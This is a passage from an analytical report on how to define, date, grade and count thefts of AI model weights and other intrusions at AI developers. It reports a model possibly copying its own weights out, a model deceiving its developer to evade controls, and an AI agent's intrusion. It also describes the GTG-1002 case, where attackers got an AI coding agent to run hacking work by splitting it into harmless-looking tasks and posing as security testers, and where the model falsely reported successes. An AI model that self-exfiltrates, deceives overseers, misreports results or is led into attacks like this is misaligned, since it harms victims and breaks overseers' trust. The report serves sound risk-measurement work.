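An insider's unauthorized copy counts as theft even though nobody broke in, because permission to use the weights at work doesn't usually include permission to take them elsewhere. It seems best not to require bad intent, which is hard to prove. An engineer who backs up a model to a personal cloud account to work on it at the weekend has still put it outside the developer's control. A copy on a company laptop doesn't count, as long as the developer still manages the machine. An estimate that left out insiders would miss a lot, since the experts RAND consulted generally agreed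 that insiders were a significant source of risk.

*Generative AI in Cybersecurity* also includes the possibility that a model decides to copy its own weights to an outside server. This belongs in the total because the developer loses control of the weights, as it would in a theft. It needs its own label, though, because there may be no human thief who has the model, and defences designed against spies might not prevent the copying. An AI model breaking into someone else's systems is a different kind of event. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion by an AI agent that reached internal datasets and credentials, but that alone isn't evidence that a model copied its own weights.

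### Losses that don't involve the weights

The Google engineer in Thiergart's example was Linwei Ding, whom US prosecutors accused of stealing trade secrets. His case is good evidence that an insider at a leading developer can get secrets out, but it shouldn't be counted as a weight theft, because documents about chip design don't contain a trained model. An analyst could still use it when estimating how often employees are willing to steal. To estimate weight thefts from that rate, the analyst would also need the chance that such an employee can reach the weights and remove terabytes of data, which is much harder than removing 500 documents.

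Source code is another common target, and its theft is fairly easy to count because code sits in files. Someone with only the code must still pay for a training run to get a working model. Code is also harder to protect than weights. RAND makes this point about a model's architecture, or basic design, which takes up far less space than the weights and which many more employees need to know. An analyst who used the rate of code theft to estimate the rate of weight theft would therefore probably get too high a figure.

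Algorithmic insights are harder to count than either. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define them as new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, including ways to train a model, improve it afterwards and run it efficiently. The definition excludes weights, raw datasets and knowledge that is already public.

Insights are spread across code, documents and people's heads, so an investigator has no single file to trace. Some of the most valuable ideas are also short. Participants in the RAND workshop said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which is central to modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

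If an engineer joins a rival and mentions a training trick in four meetings, it isn't obvious whether this is one theft, four or none, and the rival might have discovered the trick anyway. A better question is whether a particular rival knows a particular technique by a given date. That question has a yes-or-no answer, although outsiders may never learn it.

Losing an insight can matter more than losing a model. A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but a better training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, the computing power needed halves three times in two years, so a rival that obtained two years of progress could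 train an equally good model with one-eighth of the computing power. Weights can also reveal some of the methods used to produce them, so an estimate that covers both kinds of loss should avoid counting one incident twice.

Criminals can also steal access to a model without taking its weights. In what Google's security researchers call "LLMJacking", attackers take over a company's access to AI models and leave the company with the bill. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. The attackers lose access once the company revokes the credentials, whereas someone with a copy of the weights could keep using it.

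The breaches at Fireworks itself are harder to classify, and "unknown" is again the right entry for weight theft. Fireworks runs AI models for other companies, and in the second breach the attackers reached its development machines and obtained "datasets and other AI-related data". This could include weights, but the phrase is too vague to tell. At least some of the models that Fireworks runs are open-weight, so even copying one might not count as weight theft.

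### Distillation

Distillation probably causes the most confusion, because officials and journalists often describe it as theft. It means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to imitate it. Paganini (2026), in *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models*, notes that distillation is legitimate and widely used. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model without permission.

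Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused foreign actors of using such campaigns to release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. In September the NSA, a US intelligence agency, issued a joint advisory with the FBI and CISA. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports that the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said these companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024.

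A company can distil Claude without copying its weights. The result is a new model, which has its own weights and may be worse than Claude at many tasks. The company also has to pay for the training, though far less than it cost to train Claude. An estimate should therefore count distillation separately from theft of weights.

Extraction and distillation are easy to confuse because sources use the terms differently. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) gives "model extraction attacks" as another name for distillation. RAND uses "extraction" for attempts to work out a model's actual weights from its answers, and "distillation" for training an imitation. RAND's 2024 list of 38 attack methods still includes both, because the study covers "theft, copying, or mimicry" of weights.

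That scope is reasonable for a guide to what developers should defend against, but anyone who uses the list to define theft will also count distillation. The September advisory listed models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI among the targets. If the campaigns continue, each of these developers would have a close to 100% chance of suffering a theft, by that definition, in a given year.

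## Setting the standard of proof and the date of the event

After defining weight theft, an analyst still has to decide how strong the evidence of a theft must be and which year to count it in. These choices affect counts of weight theft more than counts of most crimes, because a skilled thief may leave few traces and go unnoticed for a long time.

### Four dates for one theft

Suppose an attacker breaks into Tamarack, another invented AI developer, in November 2024 and copies out a model's weights that December. Tamarack's security team finds traces of the attack in June 2025. The company publishes an account in February 2026, and nobody has yet identified the attacker.

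| Rule | Date used | Count that includes the theft |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | When the attacker copied the weights | 2024 |
| Discovery | When Tamarack first learned of the theft | 2025 |
| Disclosure | When the public first learned of it | 2026 |
| Attribution | When somebody credibly names the attacker | None yet |

Anyone making an estimate has to state which of these rules they are using. At the end of 2024, Tamarack could honestly have told its board that it knew of no thefts that year, but a count by date of occurrence would later have included one.

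The occurrence date is the right one for estimating how often attackers succeed, because it matches each theft with the defences in place at the time. If Tamarack rebuilt its security in late 2025, counting by disclosure date could attribute a theft from before the rebuild to the new defences. But outsiders can usually count thefts only by disclosure date, which is also why some forecasting questions require public disclosure. The two dates can fall in different years even for a small incident, such as OpenAI's 2023 forum breach, which became public in 2024.

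A count by occurrence is never quite final because it may omit incidents that haven't come to light yet, which insurers call "incurred but not reported". *Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents* (Xu, Sun and Zhao, 2024) arranges data breaches in a table with a row for each month of occurrence and a column for each month of delay before the report. Each row adds up to the count by occurrence, while the breaches made public in a given month lie along a diagonal. The most recent rows are incomplete because some reports haven't arrived yet. An analyst should therefore say when they compiled the count, as in "thefts during 2024, as known on 1 December 2026", and shouldn't take a low figure for the latest year as good news.

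The occurrence date also depends on the stage. VERIS, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing, is the system Verizon uses to record incidents for its reports. VERIS's *Response* guide has separate timeline entries for the first malicious action, initial compromise, data exfiltration, discovery and containment. The guide suggests using the initial compromise as the main date when studying trends.

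VERIS's main date works well for footholds, but it can put a theft in the wrong year. If Tamarack's attacker had waited until January 2025 to copy the weights, VERIS's main date would still have been in 2024. A better choice is the date on which the intrusion first reached the stage the analyst is counting. The intrusion would then count as a foothold in 2024 and a theft in 2025. VERIS's timeline has no entry for disclosure or attribution, so an analyst who needs those dates must add them.

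Sometimes the logs don't go back far enough to show when an intruder got in. If the earliest trace of the intruder is from 3 January 2025, the analyst should record the foothold as "by 3 January 2025" and check whether moving it to 2024 changes the estimate. An intrusion that spans several years still counts once.

It works best to count a theft whether or not the culprit is known, and to record attribution as a label. If a theft counted only after attribution, an estimate of theft by states would leave out Tamarack's case for as long as the attacker stayed anonymous, and the most careful attackers are probably the hardest to identify. An analyst can avoid this by reporting the number of thefts with unknown culprits next to the number that investigators have attributed to states.

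### Grading the evidence

A yes-or-no rule forces the analyst to treat a strong suspicion as either a certainty or nothing. Four grades are enough for most purposes.

| Grade | Evidence needed | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Direct evidence of a copy | Investigators find the model on an outsider's server and match it to the original |
| Probable | Strong circumstantial evidence that makes theft more likely than not | An intruder opened the weight files, and an unexplained transfer of about the same size left the network that night |
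| Suspected | A specific reason to suspect theft, but too little evidence to settle it | An intruder could read the weight files, and the transfer logs for those days are missing |
| Ruled out | Records that would have shown a copy and show none | An intruder reached a research server, but complete, tamper-proof records show that nobody read or copied the weights |

VERIS separates the question of whether there was an incident from whether anyone obtained data. For the first question, VCDB, a public database of incidents in VERIS format, has the options "Confirmed", "Suspected", "Near miss" and "False positive". Coders can also rate their confidence from high to none. A near miss is an attack that didn't succeed. *1.10 Incident Tracking and Reporting*, a California state guide that reproduces the VERIS notes, says an organisation can record a near miss and still leave it out of its totals.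 Under the Queensland Government's *Vocabulary for event recording and incident sharing framework overview* (2024), an incident stays "suspected" when the available information is inconclusive.

Under VCDB's instructions, coders answer "Yes" for data loss if they have direct or strong circumstantial evidence that an unauthorised person obtained data, "Potentially" if they have some reason to think so but no hard evidence, and "No" if they have neither evidence nor reason for suspicion. Under VERIS's *Security Attributes* guidance, a lost laptop is coded "Potentially" if its data was unencrypted and "No" if it was encrypted. A letter sent to the wrong address is coded "Potentially" if it is never found and "Yes" if the wrong person opened it.

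An incident can be confirmed even when data disclosure is not. In a sample record from VERIS's *Topic Specific Guidance*, an employee loses an unencrypted laptop, and the coder marks the incident "Confirmed" and data disclosure "Potentially". An intrusion on a research server with missing logs would get the same two codes. Anyone who reads "confirmed incident" as "confirmed theft" will overcount.

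VERIS's codes for data loss don't match the four grades exactly. "Yes" covers confirmed and probable losses. "No" covers cases that investigators have ruled out and cases that nobody had any reason to look into. For model weights, the two kinds of "No" are worth separating, because only a case that investigators have ruled out shows that the developer's records were good enough to detect a theft.

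VCDB's rule for passwords has a larger effect on counts. If an attacker obtains a single password by phishing, the coder must enter "Yes" for data disclosure, even if the attacker took nothing else. According to the instructions, this "seems a bit weird" but is a simple rule that produces consistent records. If Verizon's analysts apply the same rule when they decide which incidents are breaches, Larkspur suffered a breach the moment its engineer typed her password into the fake page. Verizon's "confirmed breaches" would then also include cases where a second login check stopped an attacker who had phished a password, which the foothold test excludes.

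Once the evidence is graded, an analyst can publish a count for each grade. The invented example has 30 firm-years, with three cases of research network access and no confirmed thefts. Suppose investigators have ruled out theft in one of the three cases and still suspect it in the other two. Reporting only zero confirmed thefts would hide those two cases. If the analyst thinks each has a 10% chance of being a real theft, the expected number of thefts is 0.2, or about 0.007 per firm-year. The 10% is a judgement, but a reader who prefers 50% can redo the calculation.

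Counting only confirmed thefts keeps out rumours and false alarms, but it can also miss thefts by the most skilled thieves, whose cases may stay at "suspected" forever. It makes sense to require confirmation for a public record of thefts, but a government estimating what a rival may already have should give some weight to the lower grades.

### When "no evidence of exfiltration" means none

A developer that says it has "no evidence of exfiltration" may have searched complete records and found nothing, or it may have had no records to search. The statement is true in both cases, but only a search of complete records would be good evidence that no exfiltration occurred.

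How much it is worth depends on the chance that the records would have revealed a theft. Let p be the chance of theft before anyone checks the records, and d the chance that the records would show a theft if there had been one. If the records never show a theft that didn't happen, then after a search finds nothing:

chance of theft = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose an intruder has spent two days on a server that holds weights, and the analyst puts p at 20%.

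| Chance that the records would show a theft (d) | Chance of theft after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 30% | 15% |
| 95% | 1.2% |

With poor records, the search hardly changes the estimate. With good ones, it comes close to ruling theft out.

Investigators should start with the record of who opened the weight files. If no account that the attacker controlled read them, theft is unlikely. But an attacker with administrator rights could avoid opening the files by copying a backup or a snapshot of the whole disk, so investigators also need records of backups, snapshots and changes to sharing permissions. If the developer encrypts its weights, the log of when its systems used the key is also useful.

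Transfer logs need to cover every way out of the systems that hold the weights, including cloud storage and removable drives. Investigators should add up everything sent to each destination, because a search for one enormous transfer could miss a thief who compressed the model or sent it out in small pieces over several weeks. Larkspur's team found no large transfer in logs that covered the whole intrusion. That is good evidence against theft, but the team should check the small transfers and the file records before grading the theft as ruled out.

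The records must also start no later than the attacker's first foothold, and the developer must keep them where the attacker couldn't edit them. The best check is for the security team to copy a dummy file as large as a compressed model out of the network, slowly and by several routes, and see whether the logs show it. A team that catches 19 of 20 such copies has some basis for putting d near 95%, at least against thieves who use similar methods.

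The VERIS coding list allows both "Never" and "Unknown" as the time of exfiltration, and a developer with missing logs should choose "Unknown". The *Security Attributes* guidance treats an organisation as having lost possession of data if it can't adequately prove that it still has exclusive control. That standard is too strict for counting thefts, because a gap in the logs would count the same as a stolen model, but it is sensible for deciding which cases need more investigation.

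Outsiders seldom learn which logs a developer had. If a developer admits that an intruder reached systems holding model weights and says only that it has no evidence of theft, outsiders should record the theft as suspected until the developer explains what it checked. If the intruder reached only an office laptop with no models on it, there may be no reason to suspect theft.

### What the law makes developers report

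Reports to regulators may eventually become the best source of data on incidents at AI developers, but each legal text defines the event in its own way. California's law is SB 53, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces it in full. New York's is the RAISE Act, which the legislature rewrote through the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, applies to developers that choose to sign it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its rule on material cyber incidents in 2023. The rule applies to companies that must file public reports with the SEC, so a privately held developer may have no duty under it.

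| Text | What must happen | Harm required | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Unauthorised access to weights, or their modification or exfiltration | Death or bodily injury | 15 days from discovery |
| RAISE Act, as amended | The same | The same | 72 hours from determining, or having reason to believe, that it happened |
| EU Code of Practice | A serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights | No injury needed | 5 days from learning that the model was involved |
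| SEC rule | An unauthorised event that endangers the company's systems or data | Important enough to matter to investors | 4 business days from deciding that it is material |

In California and New York, the deadline shortens to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

The clause of SB 53 that mentions model weights covers access, modification or exfiltration only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A theft could also become reportable if it led to a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from certain kinds of model behaviour. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk, and a model that copied its own weights out might fall under it even if no one was hurt. But if a foreign intelligence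 service stole a model from Tamarack and used it quietly for research, Tamarack would have no duty to report the theft as a critical safety incident.

Counts based on these reports could therefore miss nearly every theft. Suppose developers suffer 0.03 thefts per firm-year and can trace an injury to the stolen copy in 2% of cases. Reportable thefts would then occur at a rate of 0.0006 per firm-year, or about one every 1,700 firm-years. California could record zero for decades while thieves took several models. Any thefts it did record would also be unrepresentative, because they would be cases of violent misuse rather than successful espionage.

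The dates would also be difficult to use. A theft becomes reportable only once somebody gets hurt, which might be years after the copying. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly information on the incidents it has reviewed since its last report, so even an injury in December could enter the following year's total. The office will anonymise and combine the information, and the original reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders may be unable to sort the incidents by the date they occurred or separate thefts from other incidents, such as a loss of control over a model. Both states' laws also cover only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which would exclude the theft of a capable model that took less computation to train.

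New York's lawmakers originally passed a broader definition. The text in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) covered theft, unauthorised access, inadvertent release and the "escape" of weights if there was demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm, even if nobody had died. That version would have included many thefts and some leaks, though developers could have disputed whether a particular theft raised the risk enough. The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), has the same injury requirement as California's.

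The two states still differ on the standard of proof. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) explains that California requires a report only once an incident has definitely happened, while in New York a reasonable belief is enough. California's standard is close to "confirmed", and New York's probably covers most "probable" cases. An incident could appear in New York's total but not California's, even if the developer gave both states the same facts.

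The U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), comes much closer to what an analyst would want. As drafted in June, it would give developers seven days to report unauthorised access to weights, their theft, or an attempt with a credible chance of success, even if no injury resulted. It would also cover some near misses, where only luck or an outsider's actions prevented serious harm. It counts weights only if they are sufficient to reproduce or operate the model, which excludes useless fragments. The reports would still mix attempts with thefts, so an analyst would need to separate them.

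Lawmakers wrote the state laws to alert the authorities to dangerous events, so it would be unfair to fault the laws for being poor statistical surveys. But if the reports show zero thefts, it would be a mistake to cite that as evidence that nobody is stealing weights.

### How reporting laws change the count

A new disclosure law can raise the number of known incidents without any change in the number of attacks. If ten reportable breaches happen every year and a law raises the number that firms disclose from two to eight, the public count quadruples, and a newspaper could easily mistake the increase for a wave of hacking.

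*On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (Avanzi, Tan and colleagues, 2023) suggests that this helps explain why studies of US data breaches disagree about the trend. Two of the main databases draw on reports made under state laws, which began at different times. California's law dates from 2002, Mississippi's from 2010, and Alabama's and South Dakota's from 2018. Each new law could add breaches that had gone unreported. Avanzi and colleagues also point to growing media attention and to database owners adding new sources. They cite earlier research for these effects but don't measure how much of any past rise was due to the laws. Their argument is therefore a good reason to distrust a raw trend, but it doesn't show how to correct one.

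The laws also set different thresholds. In 2021, 14 of 54 US states and territories (counting the District of Columbia) required firms to tell the attorney general about reportable breaches of any size. Four more set the threshold at more than 250 affected residents, eight at more than 500 and seven at more than 1,000. Seventeen required no such notice, and the other four had different rules. Firms would therefore have had to report a breach that affected 600 residents in each place to at least 26 attorneys general, and one that affected 200 in each to at least 14. Adding the states' totals together would also count the same breach many times.

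Avanzi and colleagues dealt with this by using reports from eight states' attorneys general and taking account of each state's notification law. After adjusting for breaches that firms had yet to report, they found that the frequency of breaches was fairly stable before 2020 and rose afterwards in all eight states. This is better evidence of a real increase than a rise in a database whose sources change. But it assumes that firms report about the same share of their breaches each year, and they may have become more willing to comply with the notification laws.

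An analyst of AI developers should keep a list of when each reporting law took effect and which developers it covered. If Congress passed the House bill, reported incidents involving weights would probably jump in its first year, and the analyst should start a new series at that point. The analyst could join the old and new series only by checking which earlier incidents the new law would have covered.

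## Choosing between firm-years, campaigns and other units

Two analysts can agree on which intrusions happened, when, and on what evidence, and still publish very different rates because they divide by different units, such as firm-years or campaigns. Each unit suits a different question, and many misleading figures are calculated correctly but use a unit that doesn't suit the question being asked.

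### One history in several units

Suppose an analyst watches five AI developers for six years, or 30 firm-years, and counts every intrusion. An intrusion is one attacker's unauthorised presence in one firm, from the first foothold until the attacker leaves or the firm removes them. A campaign is a set of intrusions or attempts by one actor with a shared purpose and means, and it may cover many firms.

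| Year | What happened | Intrusions | Firms affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Campaign A enters four of the five firms | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | Campaign B enters one of those four, loses its access and gets back in | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | Campaign C enters the fifth firm | 1 | 1 |

Nothing happens in the other three years. The same history gives these figures:

| Unit | Question it answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
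| Campaign | How often does a group successfully go after these firms? | 3 in 6 years, or 0.5 a year |
| Intrusion per firm-year | How many intrusions should one firm expect in a year? | 7 ÷ 30 = 0.23 |
| Affected firm-year | How likely is one firm to have any intrusion in a year? | 6 ÷ 30 = 20% |
| Firm ever affected | What share of firms has an intrusion at some point? | 5 of 5 = 100% |
| At least one firm in the industry | In what share of years does anybody have an intrusion? | 3 of 6 = 50% |
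| Attempt | How likely is an attempt to succeed? | Needs a count of failures |
| Model-version | What share of models do thieves copy? | Needs a list of models |

A single firm has a 20% chance of an intrusion next year, but a board member who hears that attackers succeed "0.5 times a year" might think their own firm's chance is 50%.

### Firm-years and repeat victims

The firm-year suits a developer that wants to know its own annual risk, and it allows fair comparisons between groups of different sizes. Its typical error is to make an estimate look more precise than it is. Seven independent intrusions in 30 firm-years would give a 95% interval of 0.09 to 0.48 per firm-year. But four of the seven came from a single campaign, so the analyst has seen only three independent events. A count of three is compatible with a true rate from about a fifth of the observed rate to almost three times it.

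An average over firm-years also hides differences between firms. In *Supply Chain Characteristics as Predictors of Cyber Risk*, Hu, Levi and colleagues (2022) studied 38,345 organisations in health care, oil and gas, and retail, and found that 3.29% had a data breach between May 2017 and May 2020. The yearly shares were 1.00%, 1.37% and 1.55%, which add up to 3.92%.

The paper gives the same dates, May 2019 to May 2020, for both the 1.37% and the 1.55%. The 1.37% is almost certainly for May 2018 to May 2019, since the middle year would otherwise be missing.

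Repeat victims could explain the gap between 3.29% and 3.92%, because the sum of the yearly figures counts them once for each year with a breach. To explain the whole gap, about 240 firms, or roughly one in five of those with any breach, would need to have had breaches in two of the years. Hu and colleagues don't discuss the gap, so this is an inference. If each yearly figure includes the whole of May at both ends, breaches in May 2018 and May 2019 are also counted twice, which could account for about a third of the gap.

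Even so, there are probably many more repeat victims than chance would produce. If every firm had the same risk and a breach in one year didn't affect the next, only about 20 firms would have had breaches in more than one year. But the risk was far from equal. A statistical model that used only sector and number of employees correctly identified which of two firms had the breach about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Large organisations and hospitals were at higher risk, so they probably made up many of the repeat victims.

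Dividing a three-year share by three can understate the annual share. For example, 3.29% divided by three is 1.10% a year, but the average of the yearly shares is 1.31%. The problem gets worse over longer periods. In the five-firm example, the share of firms ever affected reaches 100% in year 6 and stays there however many intrusions follow. That share shows how widespread intrusions have been, but it is a poor guide to next year's risk.

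### Campaigns of very different sizes

A government that wants to know how often capable groups target AI developers should count campaigns. The number of campaigns is also the best guide to how much independent evidence the analyst has. However, the count gives an operation against one firm the same weight as one against a hundred, and it depends on who decides where one campaign ends and another begins.

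MITRE ATT&CK's *Campaigns* page defines a campaign as any grouping of intrusion activity over a specific period with common targets and objectives. Its entries range from a five-day ransomware intrusion to the SolarWinds hack. One entry, Operation Dream Job, now also covers two operations that researchers had named separately, so an analyst who counted names in older reports could record three campaigns instead of one.

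*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. That counts as one campaign, as does campaign C, which entered a single firm. A campaign rate is therefore much more useful when reported with the average number of intrusions per campaign. In the five-firm example, the average is 7 ÷ 3, or about 2.3.

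Published reports of campaigns aren't enough to calculate a rate. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, but Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new. Martin (2026) notes in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that the company gave no broader figures on the scale of misuse.

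### Thirty targets and up to four intrusions

The espionage operation that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is a good test of the units because journalists confused two of them within days. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company detected the operation in mid-September and spent the next ten days mapping it, banning accounts and notifying victims. It attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002, which targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

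A human operator entered a target into a framework built around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The framework split the attack into small jobs that looked harmless on their own, such as scanning a network or testing a password. The operators also told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences.

Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and exploring the network behind it, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Humans also decided when to use stolen credentials and which data to take. At one technology company, Claude searched databases for proprietary information and sorted it by intelligence value.

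Claude sometimes falsely reported successes, such as obtaining credentials that didn't work, so the attackers' own records would have overstated the number of intrusions. Anthropic validated "a handful" of intrusions, and the AI Incident Database's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025), a copy of a Wall Street Journal article, puts the number at up to four.

| Unit | Calculation | Result for GTG-1002 |
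|---|---|---|
| Campaign | One operation | 1 |
| Intrusion | Validated successes | Up to 4 |
| Attempt, with one per target | 4 ÷ 30 | Up to 13% succeeded |
| Firm-year | 4 ÷ all the organisations at risk that year | Unknown |
| At least one target | Any success at all | Yes |
| Model-version | Models copied ÷ models at risk | No known thefts, and no list of models |

The 13% is the share of attacked organisations that the group broke into. It can't be used as an annual risk, because the list leaves out similar organisations that the group didn't attack. If the group chose the 30 from 3,000 similar organisations, four intrusions in a year would be a rate of 0.13% per firm-year, a hundred times lower. The 13% is also imprecise. Even if the 30 outcomes were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 4% to 31%, and they weren't fully independent, because one group attacked all 30 with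 the same framework.

Some news reports counted the targets as victims. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* said that the group had used Claude "to breach at least 30 different organizations", and Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* said that the tool had "infiltrated 30 organizations". Either figure overstates the number of intrusions at least sevenfold. The Record's *Chinese state hackers used Anthropic AI systems in dozens of attacks* correctly reported attacks on about 30 entities and several breaches.

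Even a count of campaigns could be wrong, because Anthropic uses the word in two ways. It calls the whole operation a "campaign" but also says operators began "campaigns" by entering a target, which would make about 30 of them. The sensible count is one, as in MITRE ATT&CK's entry *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*.

Anthropic didn't name the victims, so the case adds no confirmed intrusion to a count of developers, although an AI developer may have been among the technology companies. Anthropic doesn't count as a victim, since the group misused its service and nothing in the report suggests that the group entered its network. Anthropic may also have missed intrusions that used other tools, because it could see only the group's use of Claude. CyberScoop noted security researcher Kevin Beaumont's complaint that the report left little room for external validation.

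### Attempts that nobody sees

An attempt is one actor's effort to get into one firm, whether or not it works. Battaglioni, Rafaiani and colleagues (2022), in *MAGIC*, describe how FAIR, a widely used method of risk analysis, separates the frequency of attempts from the chance that one succeeds. Multiplying the two gives the frequency of successful intrusions:

intrusions per firm-year = attempts per firm-year × chance of success

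In the five-firm example, suppose campaign A tried all five firms, campaign B made two attempts at one firm, and campaign C tried all five. That makes 12 attempts, or 0.40 per firm-year. Seven of the 12 (58%) succeeded, and multiplying 0.40 by 58% gives the earlier figure of 0.23 successes per firm-year.

Now suppose a fourth campaign, D, also tried all five firms and failed at each. If the analyst learns of it, the number of attempts rises to 17 and the success rate drops to 41%, although no firm's security has changed. The rate of intrusions stays at 0.23 because the extra attempts offset the lower success rate. The number of campaigns rises from three to four, unless the definition requires at least one success.

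Counts of attempts usually leave out failures, so attempts are best used as a unit where somebody has recorded every one. The best case is a developer that hires testers to attack it before and after a change to its defences. With real attackers, even the number of targets can be unclear. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations targeted by GTG-20006, a Russian espionage group. Some of them appeared only in the group's plans or reconnaissance, and those that appeared only in plans had not yet faced an attempt.

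The definition must also avoid counting one attempt many times. A phishing email to 500 employees could count as one attempt or 500, and GTG-1002's framework sent several requests a second at its peak. It works best to treat everything one actor does against one firm as a single attempt, which ends when the actor gives up or the firm evicts them.

### Model-versions and the whole industry

Counting by model-version suits a developer that is deciding whether it can protect one model for as long as the model is valuable. Suppose the five firms trained 40 versions over the six years, and campaign C copied three of them from one server. Thieves would have taken 7.5% of the versions, although only one theft occurred in 30 firm-years, a rate of 3.3%.

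The usual mistake when counting model versions is to treat versions stored on the same server as separate risks. A developer can also lower its apparent rate of compromise just by saving more variants of each model. One remedy is to count a new version only after a new pretraining run, and to record how long each version was at risk. A model that was worth stealing for 18 months had three times the exposure of one that was out of date after six.

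A forecaster answering a question such as "Will anyone steal a frontier model next year?" needs the chance of an intrusion in at least one firm. This measure also suits a government that would be equally alarmed whichever developer lost its model. In the five-firm example the chance is 50%, which matches the campaign rate of 0.5 a year only because no two campaigns fell in the same year.

People often mistakenly apply an industry-wide figure to a single firm. The figure also tends to rise as the industry grows, even if no developer becomes less secure, so a forecaster comparing two years should check how many firms each year's figure covers. Converting one firm's risk to the industry's is harder when a single campaign hits several firms at once.

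Chong, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber Risk Assessment for Capital Management*, similarly distinguish two kinds of connected loss. One incident can cause several losses inside a company, and connections between companies can make their risks move together. They think the first kind matters more to someone managing a single company's risk. That seems right for a developer's board, but an insurer or a government has to worry about the connections between companies.

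### When to split and when to join

These rules keep the counts consistent:

| Situation | Intrusions | Campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker returns by a new route after eviction | A new one | The same one, if the purpose is unchanged |
| The attacker returns through a backdoor that the firm missed | The same one | The same one |
| One group passes its access to another | The same one, with both actors recorded | One if they work together, two if the buyer has its own purpose |
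| Two groups break in separately | Two | Two |
| A supplier breach lets the attacker into many firms | One for each firm entered | One |
| A supplier breach exposes firms' data but not their systems | One, at the supplier | One |

APT41, a Chinese group, broke into at least six US state governments' networks between May 2021 and February 2022. *Does This Look Infected?* (Brown, Ta and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a persistent campaign that lasted months. Duo, a security company's news site, reported that the group got back into some networks after the security firm Mandiant had contained the first attack. Mandiant regarded two such re-entries in late February 2022 as a continuation of the campaign, according to ITPro's *China-backed hackers compromised six US government networks*.

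By the rules above, this was one campaign with at least six victims and eight intrusions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of American state governments' networks* (2022) also lists it as a single entry. In a count by calendar year, the two states that APT41 re-entered would count as affected in both 2021 and 2022. Unlike GTG-1002, this case has an obvious denominator, the 50 states, and at least 12% of them had an intrusion.

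An attacker's return by a new route should count again because the firm's defences failed again. One version of Battaglioni and colleagues' model stops after a single successful incident because they assume the firm will then change its defences and need a new assessment. That is reasonable for predicting a firm's next incident, but an analyst who stopped counting there would miss the second half of campaign B.

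Two actors in one network count as two intrusions only if each broke in separately. Anthropic found signs that GTG-1002 had handed its access to other teams after collecting what it wanted. Those teams would add no intrusions, because the victim's defences had failed only once. If an unrelated criminal had broken into the same firm that week by guessing a password, there would be two intrusions but only one affected firm-year.

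The supplier rule can change a count by a factor of hundreds. Anthropic describes a criminal who broke into a software provider, took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, and copied login tokens for more than 40 organisations' accounts. If the data was on the provider's systems and the criminal never used the tokens, the only intrusion was at the provider, but the analyst should record the customers' losses separately.

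Grouping intrusions into campaigns takes more judgement. The UK's Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent non-profit, treated the 2025 attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer and the Co-op as one event. Infosecurity Magazine's *M&S and Co-op Hacks Classified as Single Cyber Event* gives the centre's reasons as a single likely culprit, close timing and similar methods. The centre left out an attack on Harrods from about the same time, which the same group claimed, because too little was known about its cause and impact.

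Anthropic was readier to join cases. It judged that several groups of suspected affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters belonged to one operation, even though they appeared to use their own tools and methods. Either approach is defensible, but mixing them would make the count meaningless. It seems safer to follow the centre, keep doubtful cases apart and note what the count would be if they were joined. If campaign A turned out to be the work of two unrelated groups, the five-firm example would have four campaigns, or 0.67 a year, but still seven intrusions.

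### Which firms belong on the list

A rate also needs a cohort, which is the list of firms, with entry and exit dates, that supplies the exposure. Changing the list can matter as much as changing the unit:

| List | Calculation | Intrusions per firm-year |
|---|---|---|
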